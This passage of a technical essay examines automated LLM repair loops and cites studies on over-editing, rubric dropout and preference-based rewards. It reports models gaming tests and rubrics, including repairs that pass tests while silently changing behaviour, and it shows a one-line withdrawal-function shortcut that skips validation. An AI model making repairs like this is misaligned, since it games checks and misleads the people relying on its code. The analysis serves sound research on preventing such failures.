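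The preservation list starts empty in the published examples, so a button that worked in the original page has no protection until a repair round tests it. A developer could reduce this gap by recording what the first draft does before repairs begin. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that testing in the browser cannot verify taste, brand identity or the finer points of accessibility.

### Keeping edits small

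Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of damaging any line it retypes. Rewriting a 300-line file then carries a 14% chance of damage, while retyping three lines carries about 0.15%. Limiting edits lowers the damage rate because the model cannot miscopy text it never reproduces. The limit works without a list of properties to protect, so it can protect even those that nobody has thought of.

Models often edit far more than necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small bugs into 400 correct Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Of 530 repairs that passed their tests but rewrote an especially large amount of code, 64% added general checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's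 outputs or side effects. The tests did not detect these changes, which may or may not have been harmful.

In one experiment, asking a model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes from 19.5% of a function's tokens to 13.1% and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. Such requests have been less reliable elsewhere. When Ke, Zhang and colleagues asked for minimal changes to chip designs in *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate rose from 57% to 68%, but GPT-4's fell from 70% to 56%. *CROCODIL* (2026) found that a strict prompt did not consistently shrink a small model's edits, but training did.

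Training can also make edits larger. Ke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair chip designs and rewarded only correctness. Its pass rate rose from 57% to 68%, but the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 37% to 8%. When the reward also penalised large edits, the pass rate was 69% and nearly all correct repairs were no larger than the reference.

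Where an edit is made matters as well as its size. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents were repeatedly asked to improve code that was already well optimised. On one set of programs, GPT models returned 23 to 26% of the time to a region they had already edited, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so less than 4% of the time and spread its changes across the code. Confining edits to one function would therefore restrict Claude more than the GPT models. Banning edits to the test files would stop either kind of model from rewriting the tests that judge its code.

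### Whether small edits do less damage

The closest controlled comparison concerns answers to questions, not code. In *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol corrected answers about long conversations, either by replacing a few exact passages or by rewriting the whole answer. Both methods started from the same answers and evidence, with the same 886 answers considered for revision. Replacing passages scored 0.8 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers, but the methods did not clearly differ in quality as judged by a model. In a sample of 250 questions, neither method turned an adequate answer into an inadequate one.

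In the same study, the model revised 451 answers about how to use websites, 183 of which were correct. When it could revise freely, it fixed three wrong answers and broke 34 correct ones, leaving 152 correct. When it could only keep each answer or replace exact passages, 185 were correct afterwards. The instructions also differed, so the limit on edits may not account for the whole difference.

Both of those comparisons cover a single stage of revision. Over many rounds, Wang-Lin and colleagues found the opposite for short C++ programs, where small edits did more damage than rewriting the file, but their loop had no check to satisfy. No published experiment appears to have compared small edits with full rewrites in a loop that has a check, while also measuring what the check leaves out. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS's results do not isolate the effect of its line budget. They do show that the amount of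 change is a poor guide to harm, since the loop gated only by tests changed fewer lines than the full system and still gained hidden flaws in 22.9% of its chains.

### How small edits can trap a loop

Some improvements require several changes at once. Suppose ten functions each convert text to numbers in their own way, and a better design would use one shared converter. The code breaks if the loop changes the converter without updating its callers, or changes the callers before there is a converter for them to use. A loop that can edit only one function per round and must pass every test after each round may never reach the better design, even though that design would pass every test.

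*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) found a related limit in mobile app development, where a model that produced edits was competitive on short, local changes but weak on longer changes that affected distant parts of the code. Restricting edits can also leave answers incomplete. On a separate set of 200 questions, Shi and Li found that answers scored 51.5 with the judge after three rounds of free revision, compared with 46.8 for replacing passages, partly because the freely revised answers were more complete.

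A small edit can be harmful in itself. In the withdrawal function, a repairer could leave the validation in place and insert one line above it:

```python
    if isinstance(amount, str): return balance - float(amount)
```

All four tests pass, and the edit deletes nothing. But the web form sends every amount as text, so no real withdrawal would reach the validation. A careful repair of the same length inserts `amount = float(amount)` in the same place, so that the validation applies to every amount.

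Restricting the kind of edit may help when successive instructions conflict. The figure-drawing system in *Crafter* (2026) uses explicit changes to a shared specification instead of free-text advice, such as enlarging a title in one round and reducing white space in the next. The paper found that accumulated free-text instructions made figures less faithful, even though no single round looked abnormal. The specification makes contradictions easier to find, but it cannot protect a requirement that nobody has written into it.

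### Varying the criterion

The third approach lets the repairer change anything but makes it harder to score well while neglecting part of the work. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the criteria from the reward and scores all answers to the same question on the remaining ones. A fixed pattern that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, then earns a reward only some of the time.

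GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, dropping about half of the criteria raised its late-training benchmark score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The best scores during training differed much less between the two setups, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

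Most of these results come from single runs, and scores differed by 3.1 points in the one setting that was repeated. With the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 and 23.1, while training without dropout scored 23.2. The science gain for the largest model is more than twice this difference, but the medical gain is smaller than it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a numbered list and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, so that the reward for the list disappears half the time. This generally helped, but neither version can fix omissions in the rubric, because neither adds requirements.

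### Recovering what the rubric leaves out

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the rubric criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. During training, the total score rose while scores on the criteria for conciseness fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the model could raise its total by neglecting the others.

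Their remedy for this imbalance compares answers within each dimension and then weights every dimension equally. On a chat benchmark, it raised the average late-training score from 67.4 to 72.5, while the better of two dropout settings reached 69.5. On medical questions, where the rubrics were more balanced, it did about as well as dropout.

For dimensions missing from the rubric altogether, Xia and colleagues use a preference model, which gives each answer a single score for overall appeal. They keep only the part of that score that the rubric cannot predict:

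remainder = (preference score − score predicted from the rubric) ÷ typical size of that difference

The remainder becomes an extra dimension of the reward. Suppose a judge compares the careful and careless versions of the withdrawal function and prefers the careful one. Both versions pass all four tests, so the test results can't explain any of that preference. All of it goes into the remainder, even though nobody wrote a criterion for validation.

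This method scored 79.6 on the chat benchmark, compared with 77.1 for the preference model's score alone and 78.1 for adding the two rewards. Most of the improvement over the rubric therefore came from using an overall preference at all. The benchmark measures win rates, which also favour answers with general appeal. The remainder can also contain the preference model's own biases, such as a bias towards confident wording, because the rubric doesn't cover these any more than it covers safety.

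Both studies concern training, where hundreds of updates average out the randomness. A repair loop makes only a few revisions to one artifact and may stop after any of them. If each check used two of the four withdrawal tests, chosen at random, the unrepaired first draft would pass one time in six. A varying criterion could therefore be used to guide revisions, but the full criterion should be used to decide when to stop.

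To show that either method helps a repair loop, researchers would need to compare a fixed criterion with the altered one, using the same repairer, the same starting drafts and the same number of model calls. After each round, they would need to measure properties that neither criterion covers. Adding a group that revises without any criterion would show how much of the loss comes from revision itself. For the preference method, they would also need evidence that the remainder matches expert judgments of omitted properties such as security.

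### The lost validation under each rule

For the withdrawal function, whether a repair is accepted can depend on the exact rule. Every rule in the table accepts the careful repair, which converts the text first and keeps the validation. The other columns show which rules accept the repair that deletes the validation and which accept the one-line shortcut for text.

| Rule | Repair that deletes the validation | One-line shortcut for text |
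|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test and keep every passing test | Accepts | Accepts |
| Keep the line that raises the error | Rejects | Accepts |
| Delete at most one line | Rejects | Accepts |
| Pass a random two of the four tests | Accepts | Accepts |
| Also refuse the number −500 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Also refuse the text "−500" | Rejects | Rejects |
| Satisfy a reader who compares it with the first draft | Probably rejects | Rejects if the reader notices the bypass |

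Progress and preservation gates fail here because the original tests did not check that the function rejects bad withdrawals. The anchor and the edit limit catch the deletion even if nobody thought of negative amounts, but the shortcut passes both. An anchor that covered the whole condition as well as the error line would also block the correct change from `<= 0` to `< 0` until somebody updated the anchor.

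The test with the number −500 checks the right property but uses the wrong kind of input. The test with the text "−500" catches both bad repairs but would still miss "nan".

### Whether a partial list is enough

Each new criterion still leaves other properties out, so the process of adding criteria may never end. Under the assumptions of the theorem on omitted attributes, full optimisation drives every remaining unscored property to its floor. In practice, though, a developer need not protect everything. If three properties account for 80 of every 100 losses, protecting those three could prevent most of the harm.

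The four-attribute example partly supports the reply. Scoring two attributes lowered utility from 16 in the draft to 14.14. Scoring a third would raise it to 17.32, above the draft, even though the fourth attribute would still fall to zero. But this works only because attributes cannot fall below zero. If they could fall much lower, the loss could outweigh the gains, as in Neth's example.

The reply also assumes that protecting some properties does not lead the loop to damage others more often. This assumption is safer for code, where keeping a line of validation seldom requires deleting something else, than for text with a maximum length. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS offers some evidence for the assumption, since a limited search for defensive code came with far fewer hidden security flaws. But the paper does not report figures on reliability, so it is unclear whether the loop did more damage to other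 properties instead.

Which losses are common also depends on what the loop is asked to do. In Shukla and colleagues' study, requests for efficiency mostly led to memory-safety flaws, while requests for features led more often to concurrency flaws. A developer would therefore need to audit finished artifacts from their own loop and count the losses by type. Frequency alone is a poor basis for choosing what to protect, because some losses do much more harm than others. A bank should test that the function refuses overdrafts even if the loop removes that refusal only once in a thousand runs, but it can leave poor variable names to a reviewer.
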